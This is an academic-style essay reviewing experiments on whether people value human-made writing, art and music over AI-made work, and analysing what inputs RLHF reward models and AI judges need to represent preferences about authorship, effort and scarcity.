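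Abel and Johnson interrupted the story just as the professor started replying to a student. They asked each person how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the ending. A random price then determined who got to read on, as in the experiments with IKEA boxes.

The group who knew ChatGPT wrote the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower overall, with the largest differences in authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. But they offered only 0.2 cents less for the ending than the other group, out of an average of about 18 cents, and were willing to work almost exactly as long. They also spent about as much time reading. Nearly 37% of participants said they would pay more for human writing. Those participants rated the story half a standard deviation lower if they thought it was AI-written, yet they offered about as much for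 the ending.

The experiment rules out a large penalty in payment, but not one in proportion to the penalty in ratings, so it doesn't quite show that people say one thing and do another. Across the whole experiment, a rating one standard deviation higher went with an offer 4.8 cents higher, so a rating 0.28 standard deviations lower would predict an offer about 1.3 cents lower. Judging by the reported p-value, the margin of error was roughly 2 cents in either direction, and the experiment could easily have missed a drop that small.

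The money also went to two researchers rather than to a writer. Among those who said they would pay more for human writing, 64% gave the livelihoods of human writers as a reason, but giving up part of a bonus in this experiment didn't support any writers. So the experiment tested whether people would pay more to read human writing, but left out a common reason for buying it.

People's ratings of short texts may only loosely predict what they will pay, even when nobody mentions authorship. In *Artificial Aesthetics* (Karim, 2026), 117 people rated the outputs of four anonymous language models and bid for access to them. They had consistent tastes in style, but the outputs they found more attractive didn't draw significantly higher bids.

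Auctions of pictures have also not found a clear penalty for AI work so far. In *Valuing AI Art*, Lane, Pickard and Walker (2024) planned laboratory auctions for 240 people, using images that earlier participants couldn't reliably identify as human or AI. In 2025 they reported "consumer indifference between human and AI production". But they had planned for only 60 people in each condition. Given how widely the bids varied, an experiment of that size could reliably detect only differences of around £1.20 or more, which is a lot for a small print.

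*Valuing AI Art* (2026), the plan for a follow-up with Timo Heinrich, describes a more sensitive test with about 250 people per condition, enough to detect a difference of about 58p. Each person has £12 to bid in ten auctions for either art prints or mugs with haiku. The highest bidder in a group of four wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to them. The researchers predicted that people would bid less when told that an AI made the picture or the poem. Hamburg University of Technology's *A Silver Lining?* (2026) announced a paper by the four researchers that July but did not give the results of the bidding.

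The haiku come from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, and some of the pictures are also in the public domain. As in Abel and Johnson's experiment, the bids therefore can't help most of the makers. If people bid less for the AI versions anyway, concern for artists' incomes would be a poor explanation.

*Creative destruction* (October 2026) reports an experiment in a market for games, in which consumers preferred the AI's games to those designed by people and couldn't tell which were which. Demand didn't change when the researchers revealed how much humans had contributed to each game. This is stronger evidence against a general preference for human work than an auction of near-identical prints, because consumers knew that no human had been involved and still chose the AI's games. But people may care less about who made a game or a chair, which they use, than about who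 wrote a poem.

Results for music are more mixed. *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) describes two experiments from 2024. In the first, telling people that electronic dance music was AI-generated didn't lower their ratings of songs or playlists. In the second, which added pop, listeners thought the AI songs were better than the human ones, but learning that an AI had made a song reduced their wish to hear it again and the amount they were willing to pay. The drop came mainly from pop listeners. Perhaps pop fans care more about who is singing, but the experiments didn't test that.

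Market data show that AI work can sell even if buyers penalize it for being AI-made. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied an online image marketplace before and after it began allowing AI images, which it labeled. Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, reports that sales rose and human creators lost ground. Buyers may still have valued an image less because of the label, but not by enough to outweigh its other advantages.

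Advertising shows a penalty even without a label. *AI in Disguise* (Netzer, 2026) compared 4,633 related ads that the same advertisers had launched under identical conditions, some with AI images and some with human-made ones. The AI images drew more clicks, but only when they didn't look AI-generated. People may have been avoiding AI itself or just the waxy, over-polished look of such images. Click data can't separate these explanations, but a label experiment can, because it changes the label and keeps the image the same.

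### One at a time or side by side

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from how researchers ask the question. In *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues (2025) got conflicting results from two experiments, one in which 250 people rated art on a scale and another in which 102 people had to choose between two options. The forced choice revealed a preference for human art, and Jacobs and colleagues think ratings of single works may not be sensitive enough to detect it reliably.

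Ratings can easily miss a small preference. If everyone liked a picture a tenth of a point more on a seven-point scale when told a person made it, a modest experiment would probably find nothing, because people use rating scales so differently. But if the same people had to choose between two equally good pictures, one labeled as made by a person and the other by an AI, nearly all of them might choose the human one. Forced choices measure how consistently people lean one way, whereas ratings measure how much they care on average.

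Reward models usually learn from forced choices, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts consistent choices into a large difference in score. If nine raters in ten choose the text labeled as human-written, the fitted scores will differ by about 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9), whether those raters strongly disliked the text labeled as AI-written or were just breaking a tie. A developer who showed raters the labels could therefore end up with a model that scores a mild preference as a strong one.

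People can also value human work more when they compare it with AI work. Six experiments from 2023, with 2,965 participants, tested how seeing one label affects people's response to the next. In one, 405 people rated the same two paintings, which they believed were physical works on sale at a gallery. They gave the second painting higher aesthetic ratings if its label said "human" and the first painting's said "AI" than if both labels said "human". Only the first painting's label differed between the two cases, so that label accounts for the higher ratings. The researchers found the same pattern in creativity ratings with 789 new participants, and again in a representative American sample of 709 with a larger set of images.

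The penalty for AI art also seemed to depend on whether people saw it alongside art labelled as human-made. In the first of the six experiments, 119 people each saw 28 images, some labelled as AI-made and others as human-made. They rated the AI-labelled images lower on everything from skill to colourfulness, although more than 70% said they couldn't have told the two kinds apart without labels. In the second, people saw either no labels or only AI labels. The AI labels still made the images seem less skilful and less expensive, but several of the other differences disappeared, including the one in colourfulness.

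The gap between a picture's ratings when it is labelled as human-made and when it is labelled as AI-made depends on what else the rater sees. The gap is larger in a gallery that hangs human and AI work together than in one that shows only AI work. Similarly, a rater who has just read ten machine-written poems may be unusually generous to an eleventh if it is labelled as human-written.

It is also unclear whether people favour human work or mark down AI work. *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion*, by Yunhao Zhang and a colleague, found that knowing the source made people favour content by humans but didn't turn them against content by AI, according to MIT Sloan. In the second of the six 2023 experiments, however, people valued AI-labelled images less than unlabelled ones, which looks like aversion.

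To separate a penalty on AI from credit for humans, researchers need to know who people think made a work when it has no label. In a pre-test for the 2023 experiments, most people thought the images looked human-made. If participants assumed the same, having no label worked like a weak "human" label, and comparing unlabeled images with AI-labeled ones would count some of the credit for humans as a penalty on AI.

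People are also more likely to guess that a human made a work if they like it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people saw 50 unlabelled pictures, 26 of them by AI, and guessed which ones a human had made. Of the 9,152 people who guessed about their own favourite, 76.6% thought a human had made it, compared with 54.6% of everyone else judging the same pictures. After adjusting for differences between people and between pictures, Chen and colleagues estimated the gap at 22.1 percentage points. It appeared for all 50 pictures and was about as large for AI pictures as for human ones.

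A blind comparison therefore doesn't really remove beliefs about provenance. Someone who loves an unlabelled picture has often already assumed a person made it, and may feel differently on learning that an AI did.

### What explains the penalty

To explain why the label matters, researchers usually measure other impressions of the work, often perceived effort, and check whether these account for the drop in ratings. In some of Raj and colleagues' experiments, the AI label no longer lowered ratings once the researchers adjusted for how much effort readers thought the writing had taken. Bellaiche and colleagues found that the label's effect on ratings of liking and beauty varied with the effort and the story that viewers saw in a picture. They also cite earlier research in which people were less biased against computer art after watching robots physically paint it.

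If people see effort as a sign of quality, as in the effort heuristic, this supports the evidential reading. But the readers had the whole text in front of them, so they had less need for such a sign. The statistics are also weak evidence, because people rated the effort and the writing in the same questionnaire, after seeing the label. A reader put off by the label might have given lower ratings on every question, including effort. A better test would vary effort separately, for instance by telling some people that the poet took ten minutes and others that the AI produced two hundred drafts.

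Raj and colleagues prefer to explain the penalty by authenticity, which accounted for most or all of it in every experiment where they measured authenticity. Effort did at least as well where they measured it, but they did so in only a few experiments, and they also found authenticity the more elegant explanation. However, asking whether an AI's poem is authentic comes close to asking whether a person wrote it. Even if authenticity is the right word for what readers miss, that leaves open whether they miss it because it signals quality, because it changes how they read the work, or for its own sake.

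Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI labels lowered ratings most among people who thought that only humans can be creative. On the evidential reading, those people expect worse work from a machine, so persuading them that machines are capable should reduce the penalty. Raj and colleagues tested this by having people first read an article about AI's impressive emotional or cognitive abilities. They had checked beforehand that the article on emotion raised people's opinion of AI's emotional abilities, but neither article changed the penalty. One article may not be enough to change long-held assumptions, but this is still the best evidence that the penalty doesn't come only from readers expecting AI to write badly.

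There is some evidence that people experience a story differently when they think an AI wrote it. Abel and Johnson's participants felt less as if they were "on the scene" when they thought ChatGPT had written the story, which describes their experience of reading rather than their opinion of the author. They were also 6.6 percentage points less likely to remember who said a particular line, so they may have been reading differently.

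Chen and colleagues cite research in which people rated an image without knowing who had made it, then rated it lower when they learned that an AI had. In the experiments with vinegar in beer, however, telling people about the vinegar after they had tasted the beer had no significant effect. The AI label lowered ratings even after a first look, which suggests that it doesn't only change the first impression, although viewers can look at a picture again.

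General dislike of AI is part of the explanation for some people, but it doesn't match any of the four readings, because a person could dislike AI companies without caring about a picture's history. In Bellaiche and colleagues' second study, the effect of the label on profundity and worth depended on people's attitudes to AI. But the six experiments from 2023 found the penalty regardless of people's overall feelings about AI. A negative opinion of AI art also apparently did little to help people recognise it. Chen and colleagues found that 47% of the most negative people who named a favourite had picked an AI picture, compared with 60% of the most positive, and that the negative group were more likely to believe their AI-made favourites were human work.

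The comparative reading explains hardly any of this. In these experiments, other people could read the same poem or see the same picture, so owning or reading it gave nobody an advantage over others. The exclusivity premium for one-off human prints is a separate effect because it depends on the number of copies.

None of these studies directly tests the final reading. Among the people in Abel and Johnson's study who said they would pay more for human writing, 81% said it was more meaningful. They may value human authorship for its own sake, or they may expect to get more out of reading human writing. The participants were also judging strangers' work. Someone who would happily read a stranger's AI-written story might still be upset to discover that a friend's birthday poem came from ChatGPT, and the 6.2% penalty is little help in predicting how upset they would be.

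### Whether the penalty is fading

In a meta-analysis, De Rooij found that the size of the bias against AI art varied with age, and took this as a sign of a generational shift. Studies of writing don't support this, as Abel and Johnson found no significant difference by age or familiarity with AI, and Raj and colleagues found no consistent difference by either. The age pattern in the meta-analysis could also come from other differences between the studies. For example, a study with young participants may have recruited art students, while one with older participants recruited online workers. Even a real difference between age groups wouldn't show that the bias is fading, because young people might come to care more about human authorship as they get older.

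The evidence on change over time is also mixed. An early version of the work by Raj, Berg and Seamans, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), reported that an AI label had no meaningful effect on ratings of short stories. Their later, larger set of experiments found a penalty for prose that lasted from March 2023 to June 2024. In surveys from 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Friedrichsen and colleagues found that most respondents weren't averse to AI music. So the penalty may have grown as AI-made work became a real prospect. The games experiment of October 2026 found no penalty, but it measured demand for games, so it can't show that readers have become more accepting of AI poems.

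As people become more familiar with AI work, they may get used to it, as they did with factory-made shirts, or they may learn things about it that they don't like. Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical* reports that people find the moral implications of AI art harder to accept when they understand how it is made. A Christie's auction of AI-generated art in early 2025 brought in more than $700,000, and over 6,000 artists protested that developers had trained the models on copyrighted images without consent.

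Rerunning the first of Raj and colleagues' sixteen experiments with the same six poems and labels could show whether the penalty is fading. It could also help explain the penalty, because the name "ChatGPT" now refers to a much better writer than it did in March 2023. The penalty should be smaller now if readers were treating the name as a sign of quality, but better models shouldn't change it if readers wanted a person to have written the poems.

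## What a reward function must take as input to represent these preferences

If readers want the poems they read to be written by a person, a language model can't satisfy them by writing better poems, and a score computed from the text alone can't represent their preference. Including who wrote each poem in the reward model's input would solve part of the problem. But some preferences depend on the combination of a particular result and a particular process, and others depend on how many similar poems people have already read.

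### Two copies of one poem

A standard reward model computes a score r(x, y) from a prompt x and a response y, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes. The birthday poem has the same x and y whether the friend or the machine wrote it, so every possible function r gives both versions the same score and predicts that people will split evenly between them, whatever they actually choose. A larger model or more data won't help, because the input would still be the same. Direct preference optimization has the same limit because it uses the probability that the language model gives each text, and identical texts have identical probabilities.

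Now suppose that 70 people in 100 choose the friend's copy. Let h be 1 for a poem by the friend and 0 for a poem by a machine, and let the score be s(x, y) + b·h, where s scores the text. In a comparison between the two copies, s cancels out and leaves 1 / (1 + exp(−b)) = 0.7, so b is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The friend's authorship therefore makes up for writing that would lose a blind comparison 70 times in 100.

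Adding this term improves the model's fit only slightly. The average penalty on these comparisons falls from 0.69 to 0.61, and if they make up one comparison in a hundred, the average for the whole dataset falls by less than 0.001. A developer who watched only that average could easily decide that history doesn't matter. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes a common assumption that would encourage this mistake, that one response has a fixed probability of beating another and disagreement between raters is noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies another, that each person has a preference over a given response. The person turning forty may have preferences only about the response from a friend or from a machine, and none about the response by itself.

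Comparisons between identical texts would be the cleanest way to measure b, because no difference in the writing could affect the answer, but typical datasets leave them out. One measurement wouldn't be enough if people care who wrote a eulogy but not who wrote a spreadsheet formula, because b would then have to vary with the prompt.

### The runner and the mango

The score s(x, y) + b·h treats history as a bonus that the developer can add to the score for the text. Whether that works depends on the structure of the preference. Sandbu (2007), in *Valuing Processes*, extended the formal theory of preferences to cover processes, building on Sen's work. Write (a, p) for a result a that comes about through a process p. Two conditions then describe how much the process matters:

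- Process-indifference: (a, p) and (a, q) are equally good, for every result a and all processes p and q.
- Process-separability: if (a, p) is better than (b, p), then (a, q) is better than (b, q), for all results a and b and all processes p and q.

Conventional economics assumes process-indifference, meaning that people care only about results and not about how they were produced. The same assumption is built into a reward model that receives only the output. Process-separability is a weaker assumption, under which people can care about the process as long as it doesn't change how they rank the results.

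A runner can win or lose, and can run fairly or cheat. A runner who cares more about fairness than winning would rather lose fairly than win by cheating, while one who cares more about winning would rather win by cheating. Both runners' preferences violate process-indifference, but a score of the form u(result) + v(process) can represent either. For both runners, losing and cheating can each count for 0. A win is then worth 1 and a fair race 2 for the runner who puts fairness first, while a win is worth 2 and a fair race 1 for the runner who puts winning first.

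| Outcome | Fairness first | Winning first |
|---|---|---|
| Wins fairly | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Loses fairly | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Wins by cheating | 1 + 0 = 1 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Cheats and still loses | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Sandbu also proves that people who value processes can satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard test of consistency in economics, if certain separability conditions hold. Someone fails the test by choosing option a when b is available, and then choosing b from another set of options that still includes a.

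Sen's guest is a harder case. If the bowl holds two mangoes and an apple, he takes a mango. If it holds one mango and an apple, he takes the apple, because he doesn't want to leave the others without a mango. If we describe each outcome only by the fruit he ends up with, his choices fail the test. Yet he would happily eat the last mango if the host put it on his plate. So he prefers the mango when the host chooses and the apple when he chooses for himself, which breaks process-separability.

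No bonus for the process can represent this, because v(process) is the same on both sides of each comparison and cancels out. His preference when the host chooses then requires u(mango) to be greater than u(apple), and his preference when he chooses requires the reverse. The score needs an interaction term, which applies only to a particular combination of result and process. For example, let the mango score 3 and the apple 2, and subtract 2 if he takes the last mango himself. The mango then scores 3 if the host chooses it for him and 1 if he takes it himself, while the apple scores 2 either way.

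A reward function also needs an interaction term to represent the preferences of the woman doing the Saturday crossword. She prefers a complete grid to one with five answers missing if she fills in the last five herself, but she would rather leave them blank than have the assistant fill them in. A reward function that only added a bonus for human effort to the score for a completed grid would get one of these preferences wrong.

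Process-separability doesn't guarantee that a simple sum will work, either. A runner might most want to win fairly, then to win by cheating, then to cheat and lose, with losing fairly worst because it leaves no excuse. This runner ranks winning above losing under both processes, so process-separability holds. But a fair race makes a win better and a loss worse, and no single value of v(fair) can do both. Before using a simple sum, a developer would have to check for process-separability and also check that people rank the processes in the same order whatever the result.

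### Output, history and the state of the world

To represent preferences about effort and provenance, a reward function needs facts about how an output was made. For scarcity, it also needs facts about other things and other people. The table compares three sets of inputs.

| Inputs to the score | What it can represent | What it must score the same |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and output | Preferences about the text itself | The friend's poem and a machine's identical copy |
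| Prompt, output and history | Effort and provenance as well | A print before and after the artist sells 500 more |
| Prompt, output, history and state of the world | Scarcity as well | Cases that differ only in facts nobody recorded |

The history also has to include how the people in it are related to whoever will receive the output. "Written by Anna" means something different to Anna's friend than to a stranger, just as only the owner of the restored chair sees it as their own work. Some developers already build reward models that adapt to the person. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes several, including one that takes information about the rater as an extra input and learns how it should affect the score. The same design could take a fact such as "the author is this reader's friend", if someone supplied it.

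To represent preferences about scarcity, a reward function needs more than an object's history as input, because the object's worth can change while its history stays the same. In Imas and Madarász's model, a T-shirt becomes less valuable to its owner once someone who wants one more gets one too. A function that received only the shirt and its history would give it the same score before and after.

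The problem gets worse when the score is used to train a system that can produce many copies of what is being scored. Suppose raters compare openings for a wedding toast. A certain joke is worth 4/n points to a guest the nth time they hear it, so 4 points the first time and 2 the second. A plain opening is always worth 2. Each rater sees the joke once, and if these points are the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, raters will choose the joke about 88 times in 100. That choice is right for a single toast, but reinforcement learning then teaches the assistant to open every toast with the joke.

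A guest who attends five weddings that summer would get the following from each policy:

| Policy | Points over five weddings |
|---|---|
| Joke every time | 4 + 2 + 1.3 + 1 + 0.8 = 9.1 |
| Plain opening every time | 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 10 |
| Joke once, then plain openings | 4 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 12 |

The reward model would give the first policy 20 points. Lowering the joke's score wouldn't fix this, because the model would favour the joke at every wedding if it scored above 2 and at none if it scored below 2. New comparisons would show that the joke had gone stale, but only after guests had heard it, and the assistant might then overuse something else.

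To include the state of the world, the developer would give the reward model the number of times the guests have heard the joke. This still fails if the assistant writes all five toasts on the same day, because the count is zero for each one. Whether a joke is rare depends on everything the assistant writes, so the developer would have to score the assistant's whole policy instead of individual toasts.

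The value people place on human authorship could change in the same way. The 0.85 in the earlier example describes people's choices at a single point in time. If machines came to write nearly all poems, people might value the friend's authorship more because it had become unusual, or less because they had stopped expecting it. A fixed history term would be wrong in either case.

### Rewards without a memory

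Reinforcement learning researchers have studied the general form of the toast problem. Most of their algorithms use a Markov reward, which depends only on the state the agent was in at the latest step, the action it took and perhaps the state that followed. The agent tries to maximise its total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of the sequences of events that policies lead to. For each, they proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state records only the agent's position. Going north at every step and going east at every step are both acceptable, but a reward that doesn't depend on the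 previous move can't rule out mixing the two.

A simplified version of another of their examples shows why. An agent passes through two rooms and presses either a red or a blue button in each. The designer wants it to press a different colour in each room. The reward in each room depends only on the button pressed there, so there are four possible rewards. Between them, the two acceptable policies (red then blue, and blue then red) collect each reward once, and so do the two unacceptable ones (red twice, and blue twice). Both pairs therefore have the same combined total, so the acceptable policies cannot both beat both unacceptable ones. The totals remain equal if the second room's rewards are discounted, because discounting affects both pairs equally.

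Such tasks also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues randomly generated sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and almost every batch of 200 sets included some that no Markov reward could express. They also found an efficient method that either constructs a suitable reward or detects that none exists.

Their result closest to the scarcity problem is that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. The designer therefore needs to know which environment the agent will be in. Similarly, the joke should score 4 points among guests who have never heard it and 1 point among guests who have heard it three times, so no single score is right for both groups.

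Markov rewards can still represent some preferences about process, because the agent receives them along the way. To train the runner who puts fairness first, a designer could subtract 2 points at the moment of cheating and add 1 for winning. The reward for winning then doesn't have to depend on whether the runner cheated at mile three. But if a runner thinks winning by cheating is worse than cheating and losing, the reward for winning must be positive after a fair race and negative after an unfair one, so it depends on whether the runner cheated miles earlier.

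Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly where this line falls. They start with preferences over whole histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. A Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard ones for expected utility: a person can compare any two options, doesn't prefer in a circle, isn't swayed by an alternative common to both gambles, and has a break-even point between better and worse options. The fifth is new. Putting the same first step t in front of two histories A and B may shrink the difference in value between them, but may not reverse or enlarge it:

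u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)), with γ(t) between 0 and 1

Suppose t is cheating, A is winning and B is losing. For the runner who puts fairness first, γ(t) is 1, because winning adds one point with or without cheating. For someone who thinks cheating makes the result meaningless, γ(t) is 0, which a Markov reward can also represent if its discount can vary between steps. For the runner who thinks winning by cheating is worse than losing, γ(t) would have to be negative, which the axiom forbids.

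Such a runner still has a utility function. Bowling and colleagues point out that the first four axioms are enough if the reward may depend on the entire history h. The reward for a new step t is then the change in utility, u(h, then t) − u(h). The agent or the designer might therefore have to keep a record of everything that has happened.

A much shorter record is usually enough. If the state includes a marker for whether the runner has cheated, the reward at the finish line can depend on that marker and is a Markov reward again. A reward machine does this systematically, using a small set of conditions, such as "clean" and "has cheated", with rules for moving between them and a reward for each move. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of specifying an objective, including reward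 machines. They found none that could express everything the others could and was also straightforward to optimise. Reward machines can express tasks that several popular alternatives can't, and vice versa. Subramani and colleagues also note that many reward-learning methods assume a Markov reward will be enough.

For a chatbot, a memory of the conversation would help with the crossword, because the woman may have said which answers she found herself. It wouldn't help with the birthday poem, because the friend's evenings at the kitchen table were never part of any conversation. In the framework of Bowling and colleagues, two policies that produce the same histories must rank equally, so if the evenings appear in nobody's observations, no reward can favour them. But the observations can include things that only the designer sees, so a developer who knew about the evenings could reward an assistant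 for encouraging them, even if the assistant had no direct evidence that they took place.

### When raters know something the model doesn't

A fact can affect the training data without being an input to the reward model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such a fact hidden context. They write a rater's utility as u(a, z), where a is what the reward model receives and z is everything else that influences the choice. z can include the rater's identity, the instructions or the date, which matters if something was rare in January and common by June. The fitted score can depend only on a, so training has to somehow combine preferences across different values of z.

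Standard reward model training provably ranks options by their Borda count, the probability that an option beats another picked at random. This ranking can differ from a ranking by average utility. Suppose a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most users come from richer families and find information about a grant for low-income students slightly annoying, but the few who need the grant find it very valuable. Including the information has the higher average utility but loses most comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

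People who care about authorship could be outvoted in the same way. Suppose users ask an assistant for a poem for a friend, and it can either write the poem or help them write one. Eight users in ten prefer the finished poem, by 1 point of utility. The other two want the poem to be their own work and prefer help by 10 points. Helping is better by 1.2 points on average (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1). But if each user picks the reply they prefer, the finished poem wins 80% of the comparisons, and its fitted score is about 1.4 higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such choices, even with unlimited data, because a choice doesn't show how much the person cared.

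Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that when raters differ in ways the developer can't observe, pairs of responses aren't enough and raters should compare three. Comparing three would help separate the groups of users, but it wouldn't reveal that they differ over who writes the poem.

Hidden context does less harm when it is unrelated to the text. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that training ranks options by average utility if the hidden part of the utility is drawn independently from the same distribution for every option, and that distribution is not unusual. Suppose raters see randomly assigned "human" or "AI" labels, and the reward model receives only the text. The labels add noise to the choices, but every text gets the benefit of a "human" label equally often. The model will learn nothing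 about authorship, and its ranking of the texts should stay the same.

Real bylines correlate with features of the text. Suppose that people wrote 80% of the poems with clumsy rhymes and 20% of the polished ones, that a human byline is worth 0.85 as before, and that polish is worth 0.3. When both poems have the same kind of author, raters choose the clumsy one about 43 times in 100. Over the whole mixture of authors, they choose it about 55 times in 100. A reward model that received only the text would therefore score clumsy rhymes above polished ones. Reinforcement learning would then teach the assistant to write clumsy rhymes, and its readers would get them without the human authorship that made raters forgive them.

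*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) argues that changes to a model's design have only a limited effect on problems like this, and that developers should control the hidden factors when they collect the data. One way is to randomise the labels, so that rhyme no longer correlates with byline. If the reward model also receives the label, it can then learn how much raters value the byline. But many of the labels will be false. A developer who didn't want to mislead raters could pay people to write polished poems and prompt a machine for clumsy ones, though this would cost more.

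Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a way to detect hidden context. Their reward models produce a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number, and a wide range suggests that something missing from the input affects people's choices. They use these ranges to calculate r², the share of the variation in utility that the visible input explains. They tested this on a public dataset in which some raters had judged which response was more helpful and others which was more harmless. In one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons alone, and 0.53 for both together when the input didn't include which question each rater had answered.

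A developer could run the same check separately on eulogies, love letters and spreadsheet formulas. A low r² for eulogies would justify looking for a missing fact, though it wouldn't show whether that fact was authorship, religion or something else. The check would also miss a preference that all raters shared but couldn't express in the data, as when a machine wrote both responses.

### Does a finer description explain anything?

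All these remedies add something to the description of an outcome, such as the author, the cheating or the number of weddings. A critic might say that this makes coherence too easy to achieve, because any behaviour looks consistent if the description is detailed enough.

*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) reconstructs an argument of this kind from the philosopher John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, so his preferences seem circular. Maurice replies that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering differs from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome, because turning down mountaineering makes him look like a coward. Treating these as separate options gives him four options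 instead of three and removes the circle. The same kind of redescription applies to Sen's polite guest when "a mango" becomes "the last mango, which I took myself".

Broome asked how far this could go. Maurice chooses one option from each of three pairs, so there are eight possible patterns of choice. If the pairs are made from three options, two of the patterns are circular, and the requirement of consistency rules them out. If an option counts as a different one whenever the alternative is different, there are six options and none appears in more than one pair. No pattern can then be circular, so the requirement rules out nothing.

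He suggested two ways to stop this. One is to count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. The other is to allow any distinction but require people to be indifferent between outcomes when the difference gives them no good reason to prefer one. Either rule would protect the person turning forty if it is rational to care who wrote a poem. But applying either rule requires a judgement about which preferences are reasonable, which is the question in dispute.

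James Dreier tried to avoid that judgement by asking whether Maurice cares about the relation between the options. His choices are fine if he goes mountaineering because staying at home would be cowardly in comparison, but not if he simply hadn't noticed the circle. One way to find out is to ask him to compare mountaineering with staying at home when the alternative was Rome, two options that could never be on offer together. Mamou objects that such answers are at best evidence. Someone else could make the same three choices for a different reason, perhaps because she is homesick in Rome whenever she could have stayed at home, and the comparison that vindicates Maurice wouldn't reveal her reason. Mamou thinks decision theory assumes that the description already includes whatever matters to the person, and doesn't address whether it does.

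A developer can use prediction to test whether a finer description of the options is justified, a test that Broome's argument leaves out. A reward model with a separate input for every circumstance of every choice could fit all past comparisons but would be useless for predicting the next one. A model that receives three facts (who wrote the text, how long it took and how many copies exist) can make wrong predictions, so it can be tested. The developer can choose these facts in advance, fit the model to some comparisons and check whether the facts improve its predictions for others. If they do, the finer description has captured something stable in how people choose, which answers the charge of emptiness. It doesn't show that the preference deserves to count, because a model can predict a prejudice as well as a considered value.

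Some alignment researchers draw a related distinction between preferences about future states of the world and all other preferences, including those about what happens along the way. A system that only has preferences about a future state, such as a completed crossword, will use any method that produces it. If the system also has preferences about the method, it can count a crossword it filled in itself as a failure. The emptiness problem applies here too. Any behaviour fits some preference over entire histories, so saying that a system has such a preference predicts nothing unless the preference is specified.

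The distinction between preferences about the past and preferences about future states blurs because the present contains records of the past. If a reliable certificate showed who wrote each poem, a preference for the friend's poem could be restated as a preference for a future state in which the reader owns a poem with the right certificate. If the certificate is unreliable, a poem the friend didn't write could satisfy the second preference but not the first. Similarly, rewarding a language model when the label says "18 hours" gives it an incentive to produce that label, but not to encourage anyone to spend 18 hours on the work.

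So the reward function has to get the history from a source that the language model can't write to. A word processor's log of every keystroke wouldn't be enough to establish that the friend wrote the poem, because it would look much the same if the friend had spent a week of evenings slowly copying out a machine's poem.

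## What trained reward models and AI judges do with provenance and effort

If a developer writes "my friend wrote this over a week" in a prompt, a trained model will respond to those words in some way, whether or not they are true. Most of the evidence on how it responds comes from AI judges, which are language models prompted to score a text or pick the better of two. Developers sometimes use these judges instead of human raters to train reward models, so the reward models can pick up the judges' tendencies. A reward model trained only on unlabelled comparisons might respond differently because it would have seen few authorship labels.

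### One bus journey in thirty styles

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells the same dull story about an argument on a bus in ninety-nine styles. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) took thirty of these versions, in Barbara Wright's English translation, and had GPT-4 rewrite a plain version of the story in the same thirty styles. For each style, judges saw Queneau's version and GPT-4's and picked the one that matched the style better. The judges were 556 people, who did five styles each, and 13 AI models.

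Some judges saw no information about authorship. Others saw true labels ("Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4"), and the rest saw the same labels swapped. The table shows how often the judges picked GPT-4's version.

| Labels | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels raised the figure by 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for the models. All 13 models showed a larger effect than the human average.

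These results can be expressed using the score s(x, y) + b·h, where b is the bonus for human authorship. Swapping the labels moves the bonus from one passage to the other, which changes the difference in scores by 2b. The swap raised the odds of picking GPT-4's version by a factor of 1.75 for people and 4.21 for the models, so b is about 0.28 for people and 0.72 for the models. Between two equally good passages, the one labelled as human would win about 57 times in 100 with people and 67 times in 100 with the models. A developer who replaced human raters with these models, and showed them the labels, would get training data that gave human authorship more than twice the weight that people give it.

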